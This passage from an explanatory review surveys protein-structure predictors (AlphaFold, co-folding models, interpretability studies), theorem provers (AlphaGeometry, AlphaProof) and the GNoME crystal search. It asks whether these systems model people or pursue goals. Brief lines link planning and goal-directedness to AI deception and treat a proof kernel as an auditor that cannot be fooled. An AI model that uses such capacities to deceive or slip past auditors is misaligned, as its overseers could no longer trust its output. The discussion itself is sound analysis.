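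DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the hardest category of the 2018 CASP contest with a summed score of 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. That version predicted the distances between residues, and a separate optimisation then searched for a shape that fitted them. The redesigned network, which produces coordinates directly, won the 2020 round, CASP14, by a much wider margin. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives its summed score as 244.0, against 92.1 for the second-placed team.

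Across 87 protein domains (a domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit), AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Counting all atoms, AlphaFold 2's error was 1.5 ångströms and the next best method's was 3.5. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each structure, whose poor fit is sometimes an artefact of the experiment.

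To check whether the method's accuracy was specific to CASP's targets, Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training data, and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms. Predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein took about a minute of computing. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

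### AlphaFold 3 and its rivals

Proteins do most of their work in contact with other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 did not model those molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that also models DNA, RNA, metal ions and ligands. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, as most drugs do. Co-folding models are programs that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together.

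AlphaFold 3 relies less on the alignment than AlphaFold 2 does. Four blocks process it, and then 48 more work mainly on the pair representation. A diffusion module replaces the structure module. During training, it learns to recover the true coordinates of the atoms after random noise is added to them. It learns local chemistry from examples with a little noise and the overall arrangement from examples with a lot. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. Different starting positions give different structures, so users generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence score.

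On 428 recent protein-ligand structures, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand correctly far more often than classical docking programs, even though those programs received information from the solved structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. Its new design also introduced new errors. The diffusion module tends to invent ordered structure in disordered parts of a protein, which Abramson and colleagues reduced by training it on AlphaFold 2's predictions for such regions. In 4.4% of cases in the ligand test, it produced a mirror image of some part of the molecule. Predictions of how antibodies bind their targets kept improving even after 1,000 runs, so the best answers can take a lot of computation.

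Predictions for single domains now have little room to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that, for every target in the 2024 round, at least one team predicted the overall fold correctly. Groups of proteins bound together are much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30% of these targets were very difficult, particularly antibodies bound to their antigens, and that each team got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right.

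CASP took these results as signs of a plateau and focused the 2026 round on the problems that deep learning had not solved. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that EnsembleFold, from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, came first for single proteins, for complexes overall and for immune complexes. EnsembleFold runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their candidate structures. Its win suggests that existing predictors make different mistakes, and that some of the remaining progress comes from choosing well among their predictions.

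Randolph reports that by August 2026 DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, whose original task was largely accomplished. Much of the work has moved to drug design. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, announced in February 2026 that its drug-design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test with unfamiliar proteins and ligands.

### From predicting proteins to inventing them

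A predictor predicts the shape of a protein from a known sequence. Inventing a protein requires the reverse, finding a sequence that will fold into a useful shape, such as one that binds to a virus or a tumour protein. A common method is to put a predictor inside a search. The program proposes a sequence, uses the predictor to score how well the protein would fit the target, keeps changes that improve the score, and repeats this many times. Biologists then make the best candidates and test whether they work.

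In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) released a set of open models that cover both steps. ESMC is a language model only in the sense that it learns from strings of letters. It was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and no human writing. ESMFold2 builds on ESMC to predict the structures of proteins and complexes, and it has generated a large public atlas of structures (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). Biohub also used the models to design new binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. The binders worked in laboratory tests, and some bound as tightly as a therapeutic drug needs to.

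Design changes only some of the answers to the four questions about minds, self-knowledge, goals and environment:

| Question | Predictor | Predictor inside a design search |
|---|---|---|
| Does it represent other agents? | Nothing in its data or objective calls for it | The same |
| Does it represent itself and its training? | Only by estimating its own errors | The same |
| Does it pursue goals over many steps? | No, it refines one answer | Yes, in a limited sense: it improves a score over many rounds |
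| Does it act in an open environment? | No | No, unless people connect it to a laboratory |

The search may run for thousands of rounds toward an objective, but each step changes a string of amino acids, and people choose the target and decide which candidates to make. A design system can therefore produce something new and medically useful without modelling people any more than the predictor inside it does. If a general-purpose agent runs the search, any assessment of whether the system models people must also cover the agent.

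### What researchers have found inside

The case so far that these networks do not model minds rests on their data and objectives, but some researchers have also studied their internal workings. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how three networks come to predict that a stretch of protein will form a helix (a coil) or a hairpin (two strands lying side by side with a tight turn between them). The networks are ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a protein language model; OpenFold, a faithful copy of AlphaFold 2; and Boltz-1, an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3.

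Researchers studied ESMFold mainly by copying internal activity from its run on a protein with a hairpin into its run on a protein with a helix, or the other way round, and checking whether the predicted shape changed. When they copied everything at every block, the shape changed in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. They then repeated the successful cases one block at a time. Copying the activity for individual residues worked best in the early blocks, and copying the activity for pairs of residues worked in later ones.

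The early blocks pass chemical properties, such as electric charge, from single residues to pairs. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to charge. When they used it to give two neighbouring helices opposite apparent charges, without changing the sequence, hairpins formed in all three networks. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same apparent charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart. In the late blocks, the pair representation is roughly a map of the distances between residues, and a linear formula applied to it accounts for about 90% of the variation in those distances.

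The three networks organise this information in similar ways. After a mathematical rotation to line up their internal coordinates, pair activity from OpenFold produced hairpins in ESMFold in up to 15% of attempts and activity from Boltz-1 did so in 10%, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own activity. Perhaps the task leads different designs to the same solution, though all three also learned from much the same archive.

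*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) catalogued a broader set of features in ESMFold using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a few active features out of thousands, so that each is easier to name. A language model then labelled 5,595 features of single residues and 2,972 features of residue pairs. These corresponded to properties such as contacts, residues buried in the protein's interior, and the active sites of enzymes. Features from the folding part of the network improved contact detection by 0.32 over the protein language model alone, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

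Neither group found anything resembling a model of an agent, but neither was looking for one. Lu and colleagues tested properties they had chosen in advance, and Liu and colleagues had their labelling model sort the features of single residues into seven categories, all biochemical or positional. The studies do show what the networks use much of their capacity for. A folding network also seems to have no use for the record-keeping that Sahin and colleagues found behind false-belief tests, since it handles one protein at a time and has no earlier state of the world to track.

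### Moving parts, missing relatives and mutations

Many proteins change shape as they work, and parts of some proteins have no fixed shape. The Protein Data Bank mostly holds static structures, and predictors reproduce them. Cereblon, a protein that thalidomide binds to, is open when empty and closes around a ligand, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Abramson and colleagues also found that running the model many times does not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution. In its case studies, *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) finds the same weakness in Boltz-2, a newer open-source model.

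Proteins with few known relatives are another weak point. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while having more than 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can refine it without much more help. When they removed two large databases, built mainly from DNA collected in soil, seawater and other environments, the average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. CASP still lists proteins from viruses and parasites, which often have few known relatives, among the field's critical weaknesses. Zheng (2026) reports in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that the predictions of general-purpose coding agents also became much worse without databases.

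*Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) lists the effects of mutations among the remaining problems. This is probably because changing one letter of the sequence barely alters the alignment, so a predictor tends to return the usual shape even if the real protein would no longer fold. This matters for medicine because many inherited diseases result from a single wrong amino acid.

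### Physics or recall

The valuable cases in drug design are often new, so that is where it matters most how far the predictors have learned physics rather than recalling similar cases. The charge experiments suggest the networks have learned some chemistry that they can apply to an altered protein, but tests with ligands are less encouraging.

The Runs N' Poses benchmark contains 2,600 protein-ligand complexes published after the models' training data ended. It scores each complex by how closely the ligand, as positioned on the protein, resembles anything in the training data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* cites the benchmark's finding that the models largely memorise ligand positions. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) starts from the strong link between accuracy and similarity to the training data, and studies seven models for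 a sign that could reliably warn users of wrong predictions. It reports that predictions that agree with one another are more likely to be right.

Predicting how tightly a ligand binds raises a similar problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested a model called Nesso-1 and sorted the cases by how well the training data covered the protein's family and how closely the ligand resembled known ones. The correlation between predicted and measured binding strength rose from about 0.1 for unfamiliar families to about 0.5 for familiar ones. It did not rise as ligands became more similar to known ones, at least on the one chemical measure that *MIRAGE* tried. The model's accuracy therefore seems to depend more on how familiar the protein's family is than on how familiar the ligand is.

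A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar cases does not prove that a model only recalls, because those cases may also be harder. But there is good reason to expect more recall in predicting how drugs bind than in predicting how proteins fold. Evolution has tested billions of combinations of residues, and sequence databases record the results, whereas a newly invented molecule has no relatives to align. Abramson and colleagues argue from AlphaFold 3's results that the lack of such evolutionary evidence is not a serious obstacle. However, CASP found in 2024 that ligand predictions often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where little similar data existed. Isomorphic Labs' result suggests that better models can narrow this gap.

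More experiments should also help. Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* that in August 2026 the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached, along with an open co-folding model, so that researchers could test predictors on cases missing from the older archives.

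## Theorem provers and how much human text they need

Protein predictors can work without human writing because their data come from evolution and laboratory experiments. But most mathematics exists as text that people wrote for other people, and a system that learns from this text could also learn something about its authors. Theorem proving is therefore a harder test of whether a system can reason over many steps without learning about people. Google DeepMind's provers AlphaGeometry, AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof used very different amounts of human text.

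### Proposing steps and checking them

A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a program can check every step. In Lean, one such language, a user states a theorem and applies tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one tactic adds "P and Q" to the list of known facts, and another uses that fact to simplify the goal until nothing is left to prove. Lean assembles the tactics into a complete argument, and its core program, the kernel, checks that the argument proves the theorem.

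Finding the steps of a proof is much harder than checking them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tactic that introduces *p*, the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. This is the key to Euclid's proof that there is always a prime larger than *n*. If *p* were *n* or smaller, it would divide both *n*! and *n*! + 1, so it would also divide 1, which is impossible. But *n*! + 1 does not appear in the theorem, and a prover could introduce infinitely many other numbers that would not help prove it.

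Most AI provers therefore have one part that proposes steps and another that checks them. The proposing part can be wrong most of the time without doing any harm. If the kernel has no flaw that a prover could exploit, every proof it passes is valid, however rarely the prover succeeds and whatever the prover has learned about the kernel. In the audit calculation for Kumar and Garrabrant's transit designs, such a kernel is an auditor with *f* = 0. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so someone still has to judge that.

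### Theorems that no person wrote

AlphaGeometry proves statements about triangles, circles and other flat figures. Its test problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop between two programs. A deduction engine applies fixed rules of geometry, along with algebra on angles, ratios and distances, until it proves the goal or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, a language model suggests an auxiliary point, one not mentioned in the problem, and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the suggested points are necessary because deduction alone cannot introduce new geometric objects.

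In one example, triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides: AB = AC, BD = DC, and the side AD that they share. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

The language model learned to suggest such points entirely from theorems that a program had generated. The program first picks random premises, such as a triangle ABC with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC. The deduction engine works out everything that follows from them, including the fact that the angles at B and C are equal. A traceback procedure then goes backwards through the deductions to find which premises the proof of that fact needs. The proof needs D, but the theorem can be stated without it, so the program moves D from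 the premises into the proof as a construction step. The model then trains on this theorem and its proof, which begins by adding D.

Trinh and colleagues ran this process on 100,000 processors for three days. After removing duplicates, they had about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed auxiliary points. The longest proof had 247 steps. None of the 30 olympiad problems in the test set appeared among the theorems. The language model was tiny by current standards, with 151 million adjustable numbers and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. They trained it first on all the proofs, then on those with auxiliary points.

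This training used no human proofs or problems, but people wrote the deduction rules and the list of constructions from which the program draws its random premises. That list includes ready-made ideas such as the centroid of a triangle, and Trinh and colleagues think this is why the program rediscovered some well-known theorems.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems, compared with 14 for the deduction engine alone. A coach of the US olympiad team recommended full marks for its solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems, the two years in which it solved every geometry problem. When Trinh and colleagues instead used GPT-4, which was trained on a vast amount of human text, to suggest auxiliary points, the engine solved only 15.

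### How much the language model contributed

Later work suggests that the learned part of AlphaGeometry mattered less than these figures imply. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover with no neural network. It solved 25 of the same 30 problems when it added auxiliary points at random, and 28 when it favoured points with useful properties, such as a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle.

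| Source of auxiliary points | Deduction engine | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | AlphaGeometry's | 14 |
| None | Faster version | 15 |
| GPT-4 | AlphaGeometry's | 15 |
| Fixed rules written by people | AlphaGeometry's | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | AlphaGeometry's | 25 (24 after a correction) |
| Random choice | Faster version | 25 |
| Preference for points with useful properties | Faster version | 28 |

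The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model, because the random prover's engine ran about 20 times as fast and could try more diagrams in the same time. On a larger set of 409 problems, with the same time limit for each method, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, the random-point method 50% and the preferred-point method 64%. Neither AlphaGeometry nor the random-point method solved any of the 22 hardest problems.

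The correction in the table concerns a 2020 olympiad problem. Duan and colleagues found that one step of AlphaGeometry's published proof assumes, without proving it, that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming mistake. AlphaGeometry relies on the same deduction engine to derive facts and to verify them, so it had no separate kernel to catch the error. For their own prover, Duan and colleagues had an olympiad gold medallist check the solutions by hand.

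These results strengthen the case that olympiad geometry problems can be solved without human text, since they apparently don't require a trained network either. But the results also make AlphaGeometry weaker evidence about reasoning in general. In plane geometry, a fixed set of rules can derive most of a proof once the diagram contains the right points, and few sciences have such rules.

### Starting from scratch or from mathematical text

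AlphaGeometry2 allows a more direct comparison of training with and without human text. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) gave the system a richer geometric language, a much faster engine and about 300 million generated theorems. It runs several searches in parallel, often with different language models, and each search can use facts that the others have proved. It solved 42 of the 50 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. They estimate that an average gold medallist would solve about 41.

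Its language models are built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, but DeepMind trained some of them from scratch on generated theorems, so those models had Gemini's architecture but none of the knowledge it had learned from human text. For comparison, the team took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters that had already been trained on public mathematical datasets, and trained it further on the same theorems. To make this comparison possible, they first checked that the solve rate was the same whether the theorems were written in the special geometric language or in English.

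The model already trained on mathematical text predicted the generated proofs better at first, but the model trained from scratch had caught up after about 200 billion tokens (words, symbols or fragments of words). Each model alone solved about the same number of olympiad problems. They suggested slightly different auxiliary points, however, and the system solved more problems when it used both models.

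Mathematical text may not add anything that generated theorems lack. Chervonyi and colleagues also trained a model from scratch that takes a picture of the diagram as an extra input, and it too did no better alone but improved the combined system. The benefit may therefore come from combining models that make different suggestions, whatever makes them differ. The gain is probably small. A version of AlphaGeometry2 with the first system's setup solved 38 problems, so all the additions in the full system together account for four more.

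The comparison shows that a model can reach this level in plane geometry without human mathematical text. The same may not hold in a field without an engine that can generate hundreds of millions of correct examples. With so much data, a model can learn by practice what another model learned by reading, but reading might matter much more when examples are scarce. The experiment also reveals little about the value of text about people, because the pretrained model had specialised in mathematics.

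### AlphaProof and its 80 million statements

AlphaProof works in Lean, which can express algebra, number theory and most other mathematics, and relies on far more human text. Hubert and colleagues pretrained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical writing. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers and researchers have written in Lean. After this, the network could read the state of an unfinished proof, propose tactics and estimate how many more steps the proof would need.

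AlphaProof's main training was reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This required millions of problems in Lean, and people had formalised only a small fraction of that number. DeepMind therefore trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to translate problems into Lean, using about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand and further examples that the model helped to generate. To check some of the translations, DeepMind had AlphaProof try to prove them equivalent to an expert's version. The translator turned about one million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with many different translations of each problem.

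Many of these translations were wrong, but this does little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that the system can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check either result. AlphaProof chose at random, with equal probability, whether to attempt a proof or a disproof. The network then trained on the steps from successful attempts, mixed with a 10% share of human steps from Mathlib. AlphaProof thus learned mostly from its own proofs, although the problems came from people and were translated by a model that had learned from human text.

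To look for a proof, AlphaProof builds a tree. Each node is a state of the unfinished proof and each branch is a tactic. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. At every node, the search follows the tactic with the highest value of

γ^(*n* − 1) + *c* · *p*^(1/τ) · √*N* / (*N*ₐ + 1)

*n* is the estimated number of steps left, averaged over the search so far, *p* is the probability the network gives the tactic, *N* is the number of times the search has tried any tactic at this node, and *N*ₐ is the number of times it has tried this one. The first term favours tactics that seem to leave few steps to a proof. With γ at 0.99, it equals 1 if one step remains and about 0.61 if fifty remain. The second term favours tactics that the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets its weight.

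Hubert and colleagues list τ as 200 in their supplement. This value nearly cancels the differences between the probabilities the network assigns to its proposed tactics. A tactic with 100 times the probability of another gets a weight only about 2% larger. The network seems to guide the search mainly through which tactics it proposes and its estimate of how many steps remain.

Some tactics split a goal into several smaller goals, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof's search then concentrates on the one that looks hardest, because the attempt fails if that goal can't be proved. During training, each tactic lowers the score by one point, and the score for a split goal depends only on the longest branch. This rewards short proofs and encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

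### Training on a single problem

If a problem remains unsolved, AlphaProof can train again on that problem. Gemini receives the formal statement and writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and facts that might help prove it. Another program makes small systematic changes to the statement. Promising variants are then used to generate new ones, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem until it finds a proof or its computing budget runs out.

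This is effective but takes a lot of computing. The table shows how often AlphaProof solved held-out problems from past olympiads and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The olympiad set contains no geometry. A TPU-day is one day's work by one TPU, a Google chip for machine learning.

| Average computing per problem | Method | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
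| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first. The benefit varied widely by subject. The share of olympiad problems solved rose from 39% to 76% in number theory, but only from 11% to 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

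DeepMind had already used about 80,000 TPU-days on the main reinforcement learning, in which the system learned to prove problems, and about 100,000 on translating those problems with a model descended from a general-purpose one. Together that is roughly 490 years of work for a single chip, and more than half of it went on translation.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad came out, then tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 on all six. Experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, each after two or three days of training on variants. These included the hardest problem in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds by adding a single point, according to Google DeepMind's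 *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the olympiad's rules and gave each full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, so the comparison with a medallist applies to the quality of the answers, not their speed.

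A general-purpose model also supplied the answers that AlphaProof proved. In some olympiad problems, contestants must find something, such as all functions with a certain property, but a prover needs a definite statement to work on. For each such problem, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 500 candidate answers, which included the correct one for every problem that AlphaProof attempted this way. A quick search by AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

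Gemini translated AlphaProof's training problems, guessed answers and wrote problem variants. Newer provers rely on general-purpose models even more. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini agents draft proofs and can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps, according to *OEIS Open* (2026). In *Eureka* (2026), a general open-weight model with no task-specific training proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems.

### Four questions for three provers

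The questions about agents, self-knowledge, goals and environment get different answers for the three systems, mainly because of the text they learned from.

| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text in the prover's training | None | None for some models, mathematics for others | Code and mathematics |
| Where a general-purpose model helps | Nowhere | Translating problems into the geometric language | Translating training problems, guessing answers, writing variants |
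| Does it represent other agents? | Nothing in its data or objective calls for it | The same for models trained from scratch, unknown for the others | Unknown, but its objective does not reward it |
| Does it represent itself and its training? | No sign of it | No sign of it | Only by estimating how many steps a proof still needs |
| Does it pursue goals over many steps? | Yes, it searches for a proof | Yes, it searches for a proof | Yes, and its training rewards reaching one |
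| Does it act in an open environment? | No | No | No, it acts only within Lean |

AlphaProof plans further ahead than any protein predictor. It breaks a goal into parts, estimates how far it is from success and returns to abandoned approaches. *AI Deception* counts long-term planning and goal-directedness among the abilities that deception draws on, and AlphaProof has a limited form of both. Its planning cannot extend to people because it can only apply Lean tactics and receive responses from Lean.

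It is harder to say whether AlphaProof represents people at all. Its pretraining text came from a broad collection of web pages, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that it may have included discussions of old olympiad problems. People who explain mathematics to each other reveal a lot about what they know and where they get confused, so a network that learns to predict their words could learn some of this too. That knowledge would not help it get a proof past the kernel, however, and the later training does not reward the network for keeping it.

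AlphaProof's proofs can be hard to follow. In the examples that Hubert and colleagues published, it often uses "and" as a variable name, which is legal in Lean but confusing to readers. Its proof of a 2020 olympiad inequality has just two main steps, applying a standard theorem about averages from Mathlib and then using an automatic arithmetic tactic for the rest. AlphaGeometry's proofs are much easier to follow because people designed its language to resemble ordinary geometry and wrote a template that turns the output into English.

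The deduction engine that AlphaGeometry's language model works with may be the nearest thing to another mind in these systems. An auxiliary point is useful only if it lets this particular engine finish the proof, so the model has to learn what the engine can deduce. When Trinh and colleagues skipped the initial training on all the proofs, most of which contain only the engine's deductions, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25.

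AlphaGeometry2 makes this more explicit. Its language model receives a list of the facts that the engine can prove from the premises, another of the extra facts it could prove if the goal were true, and a third of those that only appear true when measured in the diagram. The input separates what is true from what the engine has proved, much as a false-belief test separates where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is. Unlike Sally, the engine can only lack facts, not hold false beliefs, and it has no desires. Designers also supply the lists, so the model does not have to infer what the engine can prove. Still, this kind of separation, which modelling minds requires, can evidently be useful in pure geometry.

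### Where the provers break

A prover can only work on problems that its language can express. AlphaGeometry's language covers 66% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2's covers 88%. The remaining 12% involve three-dimensional figures, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. AlphaGeometry2 did not solve eight problems, six of which cannot be stated in its language. The other two need advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its deduction engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues expect that the engine could in principle solve such problems without these techniques, but only with longer proofs and more auxiliary points.

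Lean's language is far more general, but a prover also needs a library of definitions and known results. When DeepMind developed AlphaProof, Lean's library, Mathlib, lacked much of the geometry used in olympiads, such as circles inscribed in triangles. Many of the problems were impractical even to state, so AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry in 2024. For other subjects, the team filled gaps by adding about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics. Human specialists have to do this work before the prover can begin.

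Mistranslation is more troublesome because the kernel cannot detect it. If a translator leaves out the condition that a number is positive, the prover may return a valid proof of the wrong statement. Shortly before the 2024 contest, DeepMind's translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems on its first try and 64% of a similar Putnam sample, but only a third of the olympiad combinatorics problems. This may partly explain why AlphaProof is weak at combinatorics, since fewer of its practice problems in that area would have resembled real ones.

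People make such mistakes too. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a standard benchmark because some of its formal statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Experts tried and failed for the whole first day to formalise one of the 2024 combinatorics problems. Chervonyi and colleagues, who used Gemini to translate geometry problems and succeeded with 33 of 44, explain that the task often involves rephrasing a problem and settling ambiguities. The translator therefore has to work out what the problem's writer meant. Knowledge of people is perhaps most useful at this step, which DeepMind gave to a general-purpose model in AlphaProof's case.

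Competition problems also differ from research because someone has already chosen a question that is guaranteed to have an answer using only familiar concepts. Hubert and colleagues expect research mathematics to be much harder for AlphaProof, because mathematicians continually invent new concepts and have to decide which are worth studying. They describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste, interest or beauty as an open question. A kernel can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition was worth making. The judgement of mathematicians is the main standard available for that.

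## From predicted crystals to materials that can be made

Systems that propose new crystals have a weaker checker than Lean's kernel, which can settle whether a proof is valid without a physical experiment. A quantum-mechanical calculation estimates whether a crystal would be stable, but a chemist or a robot still has to mix the ingredients, heat them and work out what has formed. Since 2023, AI systems have greatly increased the number of crystals predicted to be stable, and laboratories have been testing how many they can make.

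### Energy above the convex hull

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. A compound is stable if its atoms cannot lower their energy by rearranging into other substances, so researchers compare its energy with that of everything else the same atoms could form.

Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB. Set the energies of pure A and pure B to 0, and let AB have an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom, meaning that the atoms release energy when they combine. Someone now proposes A₃B. Its four atoms could instead become two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of

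(2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.50)) / 4 = −0.25 eV per atom.

A₃B is therefore stable only if its energy is below −0.25 eV per atom. At −0.30 it is a new stable phase, but at −0.20 it is 0.05 eV per atom too high and would tend to separate into A and AB. On a graph of energy against composition, the straight lines joining neighbouring stable phases show the energy of the lowest-energy mixture at each composition. These lines form the convex hull, and a candidate's height over them is called its energy above the hull.

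The hull changes as researchers add compounds. Suppose a database lists A₂B with an energy of −0.35. The best mixture of A and AB with the same composition has an energy of −0.33, so A₂B counts as stable. If researchers then add A₃B at −0.30, a mixture of A₃B and AB reaches −0.37, and A₂B no longer counts as stable. "Stable" therefore means stable against the competitors that researchers have considered so far.

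The energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method that treats the crystal as if it were at absolute zero. Real crystals can also last a long time above the hull, as diamond does. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) gives an example from technology, the ferroelectric form of hafnium oxide, whose electric polarisation a voltage can reverse. This form typically lies about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable one, which is as far above the hull as the A₃B that failed the test. Height above the hull is also less informative for large, complex structures such as metal-organic frameworks, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025).

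### GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is a Google DeepMind system that searches for crystals on or below the hull. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways GNoME generates candidates. One starts from a known crystal and swaps some elements for others, using probabilities based on how common each swap is among known crystals. The team adjusted these probabilities to favour unusual swaps, and also let the program replace only some of an element's atoms. For example, replacing half of the B atoms in A₂B₂O₆ gives A₂BB′O₆, which a complete swap can't produce. This method generated more than a billion candidates.

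The other route starts from a chemical formula alone. A network predicts whether any crystal with that formula is likely to be stable, and a program then builds 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising formula.

GNoME uses graph networks to estimate the energy of each candidate crystal. Each network represents every atom as a node and connects atoms less than 4 ångströms apart. Each node holds a list of numbers, which the network updates several times using the numbers of neighbouring nodes. The network then combines all the nodes' numbers into a single energy. Ten networks score every candidate, and GNoME takes the median of their estimates and treats the spread as a sign of uncertainty.

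DFT calculations then check the most promising candidates. The results become new training data, and the stable crystals become new starting points for swaps. Merchant and colleagues ran this cycle six times, and the networks' average error fell from 21 to 11 thousandths of an eV per atom. The share of checked candidates that turned out to be stable rose from under 6% to over 80% for the swapped crystals, and from under 3% to 33% for the formulas.

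The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable against earlier databases. Many of these compete with one another, as A₂B and A₃B do, so only 381,000 are on the updated hull. Researchers had previously identified about 48,000 stable crystals. GNoME's discoveries also displaced at least 5,000 older entries from the hull, and Merchant and colleagues expect future discoveries to displace some of theirs.

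Experimenters had independently made 736 of the stable structures. This is good evidence that the method finds real materials, because GNoME worked from database snapshots taken in 2021. But the number is a poor guide to the success rate, since nobody had tried to make most of the others. As another check, the team repeated some calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable.

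DeepMind announced the work under the title *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023). *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recounts that the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri objected, finding little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful. The original article is more cautious than the announcement's title and lists as an open problem whether the crystals can be made.

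### Asking for a property

A catalogue like GNoME's is most useful to someone who can search it for the right property. MatterGen, from Microsoft, instead generates crystals with requested properties. It is a diffusion model, like the module that places atoms in AlphaFold 3, but that module only has to generate the atoms' positions. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes how MatterGen also generates the crystal's elements and the size and shape of its repeating block.

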